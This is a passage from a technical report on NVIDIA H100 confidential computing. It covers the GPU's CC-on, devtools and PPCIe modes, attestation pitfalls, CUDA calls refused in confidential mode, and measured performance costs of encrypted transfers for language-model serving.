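The encryption and firewalls described so far are features of CC-on, the H100's full confidential mode. The GPU also has an ordinary mode (CC-off), a version of CC-on for profiling programs (devtools), and a mode that gives eight GPUs to one CVM (protected PCIe, or PPCIe). Only CC-on and PPCIe are meant for confidential work, and PPCIe protects less than CC-on.

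| | CC-off | CC-on | Devtools | PPCIe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPUs per CVM | Not meant for CVMs | One | One | Eight, with four NVSwitches |
| PCIe traffic | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| NVLink traffic | Plaintext | None, with only one GPU | None, with only one GPU | Plaintext |
| Performance counters | Open | Disabled | Open | Profiling tools unsupported |
| Attestation | No confidential mode to confirm | Can pass | Fails | Can pass, and covers the switches |
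| Key rotation (August 2025) | No keys | Available | Not documented | Not available |

The limit of one GPU in devtools is an inference, since NVIDIA treats devtools as a variant of CC-on and doesn't list a separate limit for it.

### How the operator sets a mode

The operator normally changes the mode with an NVIDIA program that runs on the host with administrator rights. *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide* (Nertney, 2023) listed three options: on, off and devtools. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) adds a separate setting for PPCIe. A GPU can be in only one mode at a time, but GPUs on the same server can be in different modes. To set up PPCIe, the operator first turns CC mode off on every GPU, then turns PPCIe on for each GPU and each NVSwitch.

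The card stores the setting in permanent memory, so it persists through reboots and power cuts. If a developer profiles a program in devtools on Monday, the GPU will still be in devtools the following week unless the operator changes it back.

A new setting takes effect only after a function-level reset (FLR). Otherwise, the operator could switch the GPU out of CC-on while the company's model was running, which would disable the firewalls with the weights still in GPU memory. The reset prevents this because the firmware wipes the memory before unlocking it. Without a reset, a GPU switched from CC-off to CC-on might also keep a program that the operator had left on it. NVIDIA documents the reset and the wipe but doesn't state this reasoning.

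A host running under Secure Boot, which lets a computer start only signed software, can't set the CC mode. This is probably because Linux then restricts the direct access to device registers that NVIDIA's program relies on. Nertney tells administrators to turn Secure Boot off or change the mode from inside the guest virtual machine. The second option seems to conflict with a statement elsewhere in the same guide that only a privileged call from the host can change the mode. Turning Secure Boot off makes the host easier to tamper with, but the design already treats the host as hostile.

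### Why a hostile operator may choose the mode

The operator chooses the GPU's mode, despite being the main adversary in NVIDIA's threat model, because someone has to prepare the GPU before the CVM exists and a cloud provider needs to move GPUs between confidential and ordinary customers. Nertney's 2023 white paper gives the example of a four-GPU server whose hypervisor changes the GPUs' modes as customers come and go.

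The operator gains little by choosing the wrong mode if the company attests the GPU before sending it anything. A GPU in CC-off can't produce a report that passes verification as being in confidential mode, so the company would keep its weights in the CVM. The operator would deny the company a service but learn no secrets. Changing the mode during a job doesn't help either, because it requires a reset.

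This argument holds only if the company does the check. Skipping it is most dangerous in devtools mode, because a devtools GPU looks much like one in CC-on mode.

### Performance counters

Performance counters are hardware registers that count events inside the GPU, such as memory reads. Developers use them to find out why a program is slow. The counters don't contain the program's data, but the counts depend on what the program is doing.

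If the operator could read the counters while the company's model was answering questions, the counts would give a rough idea of each prompt's length, because longer prompts need more calculation and memory traffic. The operator could also record the patterns of work that different models produce in advance and compare them with the company's. This kind of leak is called a side channel because it comes from the effects of a calculation, not from the data itself. Encryption on the bus doesn't prevent it, since the counters measure work on plaintext inside the GPU.

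CC-on disables the performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur warn only in general terms that counters could reveal how someone is using the GPU. The GH200 attack from the previous section makes the concern more concrete, because it relied on hardware that counts memory accesses.

### What devtools is for

Encryption changes which parts of a program are slow, but CC-on disables the counters that profiling tools need to show this. Devtools mode keeps the encrypted transfers and bounce buffers but enables the counters, so developers can see where their program would lose time in CC-on. In its February 2024 release notes, NVIDIA listed support for tracing with Nsight Systems, its main profiling tool, and for GPU crash dumps. Debuggers such as cuda-gdb didn't work.

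NVIDIA's descriptions of the protection that remains in devtools mode don't quite agree. Nertney says everything in CC-on stays active except on the data paths the tools need. NVIDIA's introduction to the H100 feature instead calls devtools a partial mode "with security protections disabled". Both could be accurate if the GPU encrypts its traffic but opens some of its firewalls. Either way, developers should use test data in devtools mode.

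A GPU in devtools mode has to fail attestation because the company couldn't reliably detect the mode by running its model. The driver would agree on keys as usual, and the model would give correct answers. A hostile operator could set the GPU to devtools mode, wait for the company to load its real weights, and perhaps read the counters. The attestation report identifies the mode, and the verifier then fails the GPU.

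However, devtools weakens one of the safeguards that prompt people to attest. The ready setting, which the customer controls in CC-on, turns on automatically in devtools. NVIDIA listed this as a known issue in its February 2024 and August 2025 release notes. Its workaround is to attest the GPU before doing any work.

A start-up script that waits only for the ready setting before loading the weights could leak them, because it would load them onto a devtools GPU that nobody has attested. The company should make the script depend on the attestation result instead. NVIDIA's management tool, nvidia-smi, can also show whether devtools is on. This helps catch honest mistakes, such as an operator forgetting to switch the GPU back, but it doesn't replace a signed report.

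### From one GPU to eight

Many language models don't fit in the memory of a single H100. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 GB for its weights alone, while a standard H100 has 80 GB. Such a model has to be split across at least two GPUs, which exchange intermediate results as it runs. GPUs in the same server normally do this over NVLink.

In the 2023 white paper, Nertney wrote that every H100 would support confidential mode for a virtual machine with one GPU, several GPUs, or part of a GPU. Multiple GPUs would exchange data over NVLink through encrypted bounce buffers, using the copy-engine method described earlier. Nertney acknowledged that this would reduce throughput.

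In February 2024, NVIDIA allowed only one GPU per virtual machine and warned that assigning more would have undefined results. The limit still applied to CC-on mode in August 2025, when NVIDIA called it temporary, but that release let several confidential virtual machines run on the same server with one GPU each. The plan to share one GPU between virtual machines has made less progress. NVIDIA's November 2025 operations guide still lists Multi-Instance GPU, which divides a GPU into separate hardware partitions, as unsupported.

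PPCIe arrived in 2025 with version 570 of NVIDIA's driver and CUDA 12.8. It gives one CVM all eight GPUs and all four NVSwitches in an HGX system, NVIDIA's standard eight-GPU server design. Data passes between the CVM and each GPU through encrypted bounce buffers, as in CC-on, but the GPUs send each other plaintext over NVLink. NVIDIA said in its announcement that it had removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. This suggests that NVIDIA had at least built an encrypted version, though its February 2024 release couldn't have offered one because it was limited to one GPU.

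In this mode, the GPUs can't send data directly to each other over PCIe, so their plaintext traffic stays off the bus that connects them to the host.

PPCIe is also inflexible. A company that needs two GPUs has to rent eight, because NVIDIA supports PPCIe only with all eight. The company can't profile its program in PPCIe mode either. It could profile all eight GPUs in CC-off mode, but the results wouldn't include the overhead of encrypting PCIe traffic. In devtools mode, it could profile only one GPU.

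On a correctly configured PPCIe system, nvidia-smi shows the CC state as "OFF" and lists protected PCIe on a separate line for multi-GPU modes. A monitoring script written for CC-on could therefore raise a false alarm.

### What an attacker could see on NVLink

Someone who tapped the NVLink connections could read whatever the GPUs sent each other. For a language model split across eight GPUs, this would mostly be intermediate results calculated from customers' prompts, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct parts of the prompts from them. Weights usually reach the GPUs over PCIe, but any that one GPU copied to another would also be readable. An attacker who could change the traffic might also alter the model's answers, because plaintext NVLink traffic lacks the AES-GCM tags that expose tampering on PCIe.

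When a user asked about this in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, the reply confirmed that a physical attack could compromise NVLink data. It gave three practical obstacles:

- NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can record and decode its traffic is probably hard to get.
- The attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to insert the equipment.
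- The tap might slow the system down or corrupt data, which the user might notice.

The second obstacle seems the most substantial. TEE.fail built its interposer cheaply partly because server memory comes in standard modules that plug into sockets, and NVLink offers no such easy access. The first obstacle would deter casual attackers more than a government or a large company. The third is weak, since a customer who noticed occasional errors might well blame a faulty board.

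The reply described PPCIe as an explicit trade-off between performance and security, made to meet customer demand. NVIDIA's white papers changed accordingly. In 2023, Nertney named both PCIe and NVLink as physical connections an attacker might use to read a tenant's data. In the 2025 version, Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only PCIe in the same passage, but they still write that any request or response entering or leaving the GPU must be encrypted, which isn't true of NVLink traffic in PPCIe.

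PPCIe protects better against attackers who control only software. To read the traffic, they would need to connect their own GPU to the same NVLink network or make a switch send data to the wrong place. One CVM gets the whole board, so no other tenant has a GPU on that network. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so a switch with unapproved firmware should fail attestation. Under Nertney's instructions, the CVM also runs Fabric Manager, the NVIDIA software that configures the switches, so the host doesn't need to control them.

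A company worried about remote administrators or a compromised hypervisor therefore loses fairly little protection by using PPCIe. It loses more if the operator has both physical access and a reason to attack, as on open networks where anyone can contribute hardware. On those networks, CC-on is safer for any model that fits on one GPU.

Blackwell, the next generation, avoids most of this trade-off. According to an NVIDIA reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell's NVLink hardware can encrypt and decrypt at close to full speed. A user in the same thread later confirmed running eight B200 GPUs with encrypted NVLink on driver version 590. Nertney's guide now includes this configuration in the normal CC mode, leaving PPCIe as a Hopper-only mode.

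### Release dates and required hardware

| Date | Release | Software | What customers could use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Early access | Preview version | CC-on and devtools, in a private preview |
| February 2024 | General release | Driver 550, CUDA 12.4 | One H100 per CVM |
| April 2025 | General release of PPCIe | Driver 570, CUDA 12.8 | Eight GPUs and four switches in one CVM |
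| August 2025 | Update | Driver 580, CUDA 13.0 | Several CVMs per server, each with one GPU |

NVIDIA's documents date the first general release of H100 confidential computing to February 2024, but *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell, 2024) reported at the end of April that it had become available that week. The public announcement probably came about two months after the documents. Something similar seems to have happened with PPCIe, since Nertney added multi-GPU instructions to the deployment guide in February 2025.

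CC-off runs on an ordinary server, while the other modes need a processor that supports confidential virtual machines. For the 2024 release, NVIDIA listed AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids. CC-on and devtools need only one supported Hopper GPU. PPCIe needs an air-cooled HGX system with eight Hopper GPUs, such as H100s or H200s.

Support for newer processors is less clear. NVIDIA's PPCIe announcement includes Intel's Granite Rapids, and Nertney's 2026 guide names both Granite Rapids and AMD's Turin in a general list of suitable processors. But the guide's table of supported combinations for Hopper lists only Milan, Genoa and Emerald Rapids. A company buying a newer server for H100s should confirm support with NVIDIA first.

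PPCIe also depends on the HGX firmware version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* advises against version 1.6.0 because a GPU might disappear from the PCIe bus during start-up. The announcement required version 1.7.0, and the August 2025 release notes raised the minimum to 1.8.0. NVIDIA doesn't support downgrading from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier, so operators should test the upgrade before applying it to every server.

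On AMD servers, the company should also check which version of memory protection the CVM uses. Nertney and Mandakolathur require only SEV, AMD's basic memory encryption, but recommend SEV-SNP to protect against attacks on memory integrity. The sample launch script in Nertney's guide accepts either. Without SEV-SNP, the CVM lacks the page-ownership checks described earlier. The GPU's attestation report can't show which version is in use, so the company has to check the processor's own attestation.

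## What changes for CUDA programs

NVIDIA says that ordinary CUDA programs run unchanged in confidential mode. In its introduction to the H100 feature, it wrote that CUDA code "Just Works" on a correctly configured system that has passed attestation. Nertney and Mandakolathur more cautiously describe unchanged code as a goal NVIDIA has pursued "as far as possible". Nertney (2023) titles one slide in *The Developer’s View to Secure an Application and Data on NVIDIA H100* "CUDA Applications Will Run Unmodified" and then lists the areas where developers may need to make changes.

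The claim holds for most programs that compute on a single GPU. The exceptions mostly follow from the design. A CUDA call works if the driver can encrypt the data before it leaves the CVM, but it runs more slowly if the driver has to replace direct access with a copy. NVIDIA usually doesn't support a call if the driver cannot encrypt the data or if the call involves a device without the keys.

| What the program does | Typical calls | Result in confidential mode |
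| --- | --- | --- |
| Allocates GPU memory and runs GPU programs | `cudaMalloc`, kernel launches | Works, though launches can take longer |
| Copies ordinary buffers | `cudaMemcpy`, `cudaMemcpyAsync` | Works, with encryption on the way |
| Uses managed memory | `cudaMallocManaged` | Works through encrypted page migration |
| Allocates pinned memory | `cudaMallocHost`, `cudaHostAlloc` | Works, but as managed memory |
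| Pins memory it already has | `cudaHostRegister` | Refused |
| Copies between CPU memory and a CUDA array | `cudaMemcpy2DToArray` | Refused |
| Makes the GPU wait for a value in pinned CPU memory | `cuStreamWaitValue32` | Refused |
| Imports memory from outside CUDA | `cudaImportExternalMemory` | Refused |

According to NVIDIA's November 2025 operations guide, the refused calls return `CUDA_ERROR_NOT_SUPPORTED`, so a program that checks its return codes will detect the failure immediately.

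### Calculations and libraries

CUDA kernels, the programs that run on the GPU, work on plaintext inside the compute protected region, so their code doesn't need to change. Ordinary copies don't need new code either, because the driver handles the encryption. However, even an asynchronous copy now takes CPU time.

Programmatic Dependent Launch normally lets a second kernel start before the first has finished. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, programs that use it in confidential computing mode should still run correctly, but the kernels won't overlap as expected. The feature behaves normally in CUDA Graphs, which submit a whole set of operations together, according to the operations guide.

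Most programs also depend on NVIDIA's libraries. Nertney's 2023 slides list more than a dozen as working in confidential mode, including cuBLAS for matrix calculations, cuFFT for Fourier transforms and NPP for image and signal processing. But NVIDIA warned in February 2024 and again in August 2025 that NPP might not work because parts of it use pinned memory.

The evidence that confidential mode breaks cuFFT is weaker. In *cuFFT (libcufft) crashes on H100 in Confidential Computing (CC) mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user with driver 590.48.01 reports that cuFFT can't prepare even a 512-point transform. Memory allocation, copies and cuBLAS all work on the same machine, and two versions of cuFFT fail in the same way. The user says cuFFT works on the same H100 with confidential mode off, but then describes the working H100 as being in a different computing environment, so confidential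 mode may not be the only difference.

The thread's explanation, that confidential mode hides hardware details cuFFT needs, is a guess, and the failure doesn't follow from NVIDIA's published restrictions. Companies that depend on cuFFT should test it in confidential mode before renting many GPUs.

### Managed and pinned memory

CUDA programs can still use unified virtual memory (UVM) in confidential mode, and Nertney describes `cudaMallocManaged` as "fully supported". The GPU and CPU can no longer access the same page, but UVM never required simultaneous access. A program calls `cudaMallocManaged` and gets one pointer that works on both processors, and UVM moves each page to whichever processor needs it. In confidential mode, UVM encrypts the page before moving it through a bounce buffer.

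Pinned memory changes more. An operating system can normally move a page or write it to disk, which would disrupt a GPU reading it by DMA. Programs therefore use `cudaMallocHost` or `cudaHostAlloc` to get pages that stay in place. On an ordinary server, the GPU can copy from these pages in the background, and a kernel can read them over PCIe without a copy.

The processor blocks the GPU from directly accessing a CVM's private memory. When a program requests pinned host memory, the driver therefore gives it managed memory instead, as described in Nertney's 2023 white paper. According to the slides, UVM prefers to keep these pages in CPU memory. The program's pointer still works, but when a kernel uses it, UVM has to encrypt and move the page first.

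Confidential computing mode removes the main advantage of pinned memory, and how much this slows a program depends on how the program uses that memory. A program that copies a large buffer once and then computes for a long time may slow down very little. A kernel that reads a few bytes from each of many pages would slow down more, because each page has to cross the bus. So would a program in which the CPU and GPU repeatedly check the same flag, since the flag's page could keep moving between them.

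The substitution can also affect software that inspects pointers. In protected PCIe (PPCIe) mode, the H100's eight-GPU mode, `cuPointerGetAttribute` reports memory from `cudaMallocHost` as managed and gives its type as device memory. A library that uses this function to choose a copying method might choose the wrong one.

Some of the confusion about unified memory may come from NVIDIA's February 2024 release notes for driver 550.54.15 and CUDA 12.4. In them, NVIDIA said that CUDA functions using pinned host memory were not supported and recommended unified memory instead. Taken literally, this would rule out `cudaMallocHost` and contradict both Nertney's 2023 account and the 2025 operations guide. NVIDIA probably meant that the GPU couldn't access pinned memory directly. The August 2025 notes no longer include this general restriction, but still list pinned memory as unsupported in their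 warning about NPP.

### Why NVIDIA refuses some calls

`cudaHostRegister` pins memory that the program has already obtained from `malloc` and lets the GPU access it. The driver can supply managed pages for `cudaMallocHost` because it chooses the memory, whereas data passed to `cudaHostRegister` is already in private memory and the program already has pointers to it. The driver could convert those pages to shared memory, but the hypervisor could then read them too.

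Nertney wrote in 2023 that few NVIDIA libraries used this function and that the company was changing those that did. The slides recommend that other programs replace it with CUDA's allocation functions.

`cuStreamWaitValue32` pauses a queue of GPU work until a number in memory reaches a chosen value. If the number is in pinned CPU memory, the GPU has to keep checking it directly, so there is no copy for the driver to encrypt. According to Nertney's slides, these operations still work on values in GPU memory.

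In confidential mode, CUDA programs cannot copy data between CPU memory and CUDA arrays. NVIDIA's stated reason is that such a copy may change the data's layout. A CUDA array stores an image or grid in small blocks, so that neighbouring points are close together in memory. Textures often use this block-linear layout, while CPU programs usually store the same image row by row. Normally, a copy can rearrange the data as it crosses the bus.

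A program can get around this, and keep the encrypted transfer simple, by copying the rows to ordinary GPU memory and then having a kernel write them into the array. Neither the August nor the November 2025 list of refused calls includes `cuMemcpyDtoA`, the CUDA function for copying from GPU memory to an array. However, the November list does include `cuMemcpyAtoA`, which copies between two arrays and shouldn't need to cross the bus, so developers should test any array copy they rely on.

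The array restriction also accounts for more of NVIDIA's failing sample programs than the company's first explanation did. In February 2024, NVIDIA listed 12 samples that wouldn't run and attributed the failures to pinned memory or video. Six of them have "Texture" in their names, and all six were still on the list in August 2025.

**Importing outside resources.** CUDA can normally use memory and synchronization signals created by other software, such as a Vulkan graphics program. NVIDIA says it doesn't let a protected environment interact with external resources in this way. Graphics interoperability with OpenGL, Direct3D, Vulkan and several others is unavailable for a similar reason, and Nertney adds that Hopper's confidential mode supports only computing. This matters little to most H100 owners, who didn't buy the chip for graphics.

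GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read or write GPU memory without passing the data through the CPU. In confidential mode, the GPU's firewall blocks the card from the protected region. Opening the firewall wouldn't help much, because the card has no keys and could only transmit plaintext. Nertney's reason is that trust exists only between the CPU and the GPU.

When a company trains one model across several servers, the data sent between GPUs on different servers therefore has to pass through the confidential virtual machine (CVM) on each server. The sending GPU encrypts the data for its CVM, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the network. The receiving CVM decrypts the data and encrypts it again for its own GPU.

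### What NVIDIA may enable later

In its August 2025 release notes for driver 580.65.06 and CUDA 13.0, NVIDIA distinguishes features that are incompatible with confidential computing from those it might enable in a future release.

| Incompatible | Might be enabled later |
| --- | --- |
| `cudaHostRegister` and its driver equivalent | `cudaEventElapsedTime`, which times GPU work |
| Copies between CPU memory and arrays | `cuMemBatchDecompressAsync`, which decompresses data |
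| Stream memory operations on pinned CPU memory | Multi-Process Service |
| External memory, semaphores and graphics | CUDA minor version compatibility |
| GPUDirect RDMA | CUDA forward compatibility |

Some features described as "incompatible" could still be made to work. For example, a future driver could split an array copy into two steps, much as a program can do today. Letting the GPU read memory from `malloc` is harder, because the processor blocks it.

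Multi-Process Service lets several programs share a GPU more efficiently. Without it, each program has its own context, the state CUDA keeps for it on the GPU. In February 2024, NVIDIA allowed at most 18 contexts at once in confidential mode because the GPU had a limited number of secure copy channels. The November 2025 guide no longer gives a number and says the limit depends on the GPU and the system. A server that runs many small models in separate programs could reach this limit before it runs out of memory.

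Confidential mode lacks the compatibility features that normally allow a program built with a newer version of CUDA to run on an older driver. A company that downloads a container with newer CUDA libraries may therefore also have to update the driver in its CVM, and then check the new attestation measurements.

NVIDIA listed `cudaEventElapsedTime` as unsupported in August 2025, but in its November guide it describes the function as "Inaccurate" and advises against using it. An inaccurate function is arguably worse than an unsupported one for an unsuspecting developer, because it may return a wrong time without an error. Software that times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest could choose a slow one.

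The November 2025 guide has the most recent detailed list, but NVIDIA doesn't tie it to a driver version. The cuFFT report shows that people are already using driver 590, so the list is best used as a starting point for their own tests.

### Programs that use several GPUs

On an ordinary server, one GPU can read another's memory directly, which CUDA calls peer access. In full confidential mode, a CVM has only one GPU, so peer access is impossible and `cudaDeviceCanAccessPeer` returns the "not supported" error. Programmers usually expect this function to succeed and report whether peer access is possible, so a program that treats every error as fatal may stop even if it needs only one GPU.

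PPCIe allows peer access only over NVLink. In this mode, NVIDIA supports only its own communication library, NCCL, which many machine-learning frameworks already use. Developers should choose NCCL 2.26.3 or later, because 2.26.2 has a known slowdown in this mode.

Programs that manage their own transfers between GPUs can't use `cudaMemcpyPeer`, the function designed for this, because it returns an error even in PPCIe. They can use `cudaMemcpyAsync` if they first enable peer access between the two GPUs. Without peer access, CUDA normally routes the copy through CPU memory, which also fails in PPCIe.

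CUDA's interprocess communication (IPC) lets separate programs share GPU memory. It works with one GPU, although NVIDIA's sample for it was on the 2024 list of failures, but it doesn't work in PPCIe. If the company's serving software has its own IPC-based method for exchanging results between GPUs, the company will need to turn that method off and use NCCL.

A user on NVIDIA's forum quotes these limits from the driver 570 release notes in *Questions about PPCIe Mode Behaviors and CUDA IPC Support* and asks why they exist, since all the GPUs belong to the same CVM and should trust each other. NVIDIA has not answered in the thread.

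PPCIe supports CUDA's newer way to share GPU memory, `cuMemImportFromShareableHandle`, but copies between the CPU and the imported memory may fail if the memory is on a GPU that the importing program can't see. Each program gets its copy-engine keys from the kernel driver, so the cause may be that the program doesn't have the keys for the hidden GPU. Developers often show each program only one GPU to keep their work separate, which could trigger this failure.

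### An example

Suppose the company has a small C program that loads some data, copies it to the GPU and measures how long the copy takes:

```c
float *h = malloc(bytes);
cudaHostRegister(h, bytes, cudaHostRegisterDefault);
load_data(h);

cudaEventRecord(start, stream);
cudaMemcpyAsync(d, h, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice, stream);
cudaEventRecord(stop, stream);
cudaEventSynchronize(stop);
cudaEventElapsedTime(&ms, start, stop);

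cudaHostUnregister(h);
free(h);
```

`cudaHostRegister` and `cudaHostUnregister` both return errors. If the program ignores the first error, the data will probably still reach the GPU, because `malloc` provided usable memory and the driver can encrypt from it. However, a later call to `cudaGetLastError` may return the old error, making it look as if an unrelated line failed. The time in `ms` is unreliable even if `cudaEventElapsedTime` returns success.

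The following version avoids all three calls. Here `seconds()` stands for any function that reads a steady clock on the CPU:

```c
float *h;
cudaMallocHost((void **)&h, bytes);
load_data(h);

cudaStreamSynchronize(stream);
double t0 = seconds();
cudaMemcpyAsync(d, h, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice, stream);
cudaStreamSynchronize(stream);
double ms = 1000 * (seconds() - t0);

cudaFreeHost(h);
```

The first `cudaStreamSynchronize` waits for any earlier work, and the second waits for the copy to finish. The measurement includes the CPU's encryption time, which the company needs to know, and a small synchronization delay. For tiny copies, timing a large batch and dividing by the number of copies would be better.

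If the program can't change how its memory is allocated, perhaps because another library allocates it, the developer can keep `malloc` and delete the two registration lines. `cudaMallocHost` is still the better choice for code that also runs on ordinary servers, where it provides real pinned memory.

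## What the encryption costs in speed

Confidential mode barely slows the H100's own calculations, but it slows almost every transfer across the bus. A company that loads its model once and then exchanges short messages with it may lose only a few percent of its throughput. If the model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the loss can exceed 80%.

### Where the time goes

Encryption on the CVM's processor is the main bottleneck for large transfers. In 2023, NVIDIA put the limit at about 4 GB/s. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024) measured 5.83 GB/s for large copies to an H100 in *PipeLLM*, compared with 55.31 GB/s in ordinary mode. Yin and Wang (2026) measured 10.03 GB/s to an H200 and 10.35 GB/s back in *The Serialized Bridge*, compared with about 55 GB/s each way in ordinary mode. The H200 is a Hopper GPU like the H100 but with more memory, so an H100 with current software probably performs similarly.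 Nobody has isolated the reason for the improvement. The tests used different processors and drivers, and NVIDIA lists unspecified performance optimizations in its 2024 general release.

The bounce buffer also adds a copy. Tan and colleagues found that CUDA encrypts data from private memory directly into shared memory, so it encrypts and copies in one pass. But even without the delay from encryption, their transfers reached only about 40 GB/s. They don't explain the remaining gap, which could come from staging the data or from decryption on the GPU.

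Every transfer, however small, also has a fixed delay. In the same tests, a 32-byte copy to the H100 took 14.93 microseconds (µs) instead of 1.43 µs. On Blackwell, Yin and Wang's 32-byte copies took about 40 µs. They also give a figure of about 330 µs per copy, which seems to describe copies for which the program also allocates new memory.

Kernel launches are slower in confidential mode because the driver has to protect the commands. The clearest measurement is in Confidential.ai's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, where a test program on a B200 took 3.45 µs per launch in ordinary mode and 15.7 µs in confidential mode. These figures are only a rough guide to the H100. Confidential.ai attributes the delay to encrypted commands passing through the GSP, which is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that CUDA's user-mode driver handles launches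 without the kernel driver.

Calculations on data already in the GPU run at almost full speed. Yin and Wang found computing speed and memory bandwidth close to normal on the H200. On a B300, a Blackwell GPU, large matrix multiplications ran at 99.8% of normal speed, but a memory test ran about 9% slower.

### A simple model of the cost

A short formula gives a rough estimate of how long a job takes:

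T = C + B/W + n·d

C is the job's running time excluding large transfers and added delays, B is the number of bytes that cross the bus, and W is the bandwidth. The last term covers launches and small copies, where n is their number and d is the delay confidential mode adds to each. The formula assumes nothing overlaps, so it overestimates the time if the CPU can encrypt or launch work while the GPU is busy.

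Suppose the company loads 16 GB of weights, about the size of Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per parameter. Almost all the time is in the B/W term:

| Bandwidth | Time to transfer 16 GB |
| --- | --- |
| 4 GB/s (NVIDIA's 2023 figure) | 4.0 seconds |
| 5.83 GB/s (H100, 2024) | 2.7 seconds |
| 10.03 GB/s (H200, 2026) | 1.6 seconds |
| 55 GB/s (ordinary mode) | 0.3 seconds |

The fixed delays hardly matter when loading a model. Even if the driver split the weights into 8,000 pieces of 2 MB and each piece added 13.5 µs, the total delay would be about a tenth of a second. A company that loads its model once a day won't notice the slowdown.

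Once the weights are on the GPU, generating text moves little data across the bus. For each token (a word or part of a word), the CVM sends input, launches the model's kernels and reads back the result. If 4 KB crosses the bus, the transfer takes 1 µs at 4 GB/s, so the overhead of launches and small copies affects speed far more than bandwidth does.

Published measurements fit this. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H100 NVL with 94 GB of memory. It generated 132.4 tokens a second in ordinary mode and 123.3 in confidential mode, a difference of about 0.55 milliseconds per token. Bandwidth alone would explain the extra time only if about 2 MB crossed the bus for every token, which is implausible for text. About 46 launches at 12 µs each would account for it.

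Serving several users at once reduces the relative slowdown. If the GPU generates a token for each of 32 users in one step, a single set of kernel launches produces 32 tokens. The step also takes longer to compute, so the same launch delay is a smaller share of the total time.

### Models that fit in the GPU's memory

The 2024 Hopper study was an early attempt to measure these effects on language models. Most of its authors worked at Phala Network, which develops confidential computing software and so has an interest in the result. Using vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, Zhu and colleagues measured speed losses on the H100 of 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 4.6% for a 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model. They found no measurable loss for Llama 3.1 70B and concluded that larger models lose less speed.

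The 70B model showed little slowdown because it was already running slowly. To fit it on one GPU, the team compressed it to four bits per parameter, and it generated only about 2.5 tokens a second in either mode. At 400 ms per token, an extra 0.55 ms is a loss of about 0.1%. The GPU should need only about 9 ms to read the 35 GB of compressed weights, so better software could run the model many times faster, and the same delay would then be noticeable.

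The 8B model's first token also took 19% longer to appear in confidential mode. The wait rose from 24 to 29 ms, a difference that a person using a chatbot wouldn't notice.

A year later, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich obtained similar results in *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). An H100 lost 4–8% of its throughput, and the loss shrank as they increased the batch size or input length. They also ran Llama 2 entirely on Intel processors, where TDX reduced throughput by about 3–7% compared with an ordinary virtual machine. GPU studies often turn on the CVM and the GPU's confidential mode together, so some of the overhead they measure may come from the CVM. That share is probably smaller than in the processor-only test, because the processor does much less of the work when there is a GPU.

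The July 2026 benchmark found a larger cost. Staff at Anonym, part of Mozilla, ran *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* on a Google Cloud machine with 26 virtual processors and one 80 GB H100. They sent 10 requests a second to Mistral-7B and 5 a second to Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| Measurement | Mistral-7B, ordinary | Mistral-7B, confidential | Qwen3-30B-A3B, ordinary | Qwen3-30B-A3B, confidential |
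| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to first token | 280 s | 341 s | 395 s | 504 s |
| Average time to complete a request | 315 s | 381 s | 415 s | 527 s |
| Total tokens per second | 1,459 | 1,239 | 994 | 820 |

Requests took about 21% longer for Mistral-7B and 27–29% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B, depending on whether one compares averages or medians. The median wait for Qwen's first token rose by nearly 30%.

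These latency figures mostly reflect time spent waiting in a queue. In a separate test with up to 100 simultaneous requests, the H100 in ordinary mode completed only about 1.5 Mistral requests a second, but the team sent 10 a second in the main test. Qwen peaked at about one a second and was sent 5. Requests piled up, causing waits of several minutes, and a slightly slower GPU made the queue grow faster. After the first token appeared, the rest of the answer took about 15% longer in confidential mode for both models, which is a better estimate of the slowdown a user would notice on a server with spare capacity.

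The study's throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% also need converting before comparison with other results, because the Anonym team divided each gap by the throughput in confidential mode. Dividing by the ordinary throughput, as Zhu and colleagues did, gives losses of 15.0% for Mistral and 17.5% for Qwen.

Qwen lost slightly more despite being the larger model, which seems to contradict the 2024 study. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, so it may do less computing per token than Mistral-7B. Fixed delays would then make up a larger share of the total time. The team didn't profile the GPU, so this explanation is untested.

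Confidential mode can slow a server most when it is close to its limit. With 32 Qwen requests in progress, the confidential server had reached its maximum of 0.84 requests a second, while the ordinary one could still go faster. The median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds in ordinary mode. The team suggests reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point, then testing with real traffic.

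Yin and Wang traced a similar loss on an H200 to the way vLLM schedules its work. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while the previous step's results are still returning to the CPU. They tried the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6-27B with this overlap on and off:

| vLLM setting | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap on (default) | 3,497 tokens/s | 3,106 tokens/s | 11% |
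| Overlap off | 3,174 tokens/s | 3,133 tokens/s | 1% |

Overlap raised throughput by 10% in ordinary mode but didn't help in confidential mode, and this difference accounts for most of the 11% loss. Turning overlap off makes the percentage loss much smaller, mainly because ordinary mode slows down. The confidential server doesn't get noticeably faster.

### Models that keep crossing the bus

The losses are much larger when the server has to move weights while running the model. OPT-66B needs about 132 GB, so Tan and colleagues kept part of it in the CVM's memory and sent layers to an 80 GB H100 as needed. Throughput fell by 83–88%, close to what the formula predicts. If transfers take nearly all the time, throughput should fall in proportion to bandwidth, which dropped by 89%, from 55.31 to 5.83 GB/s.

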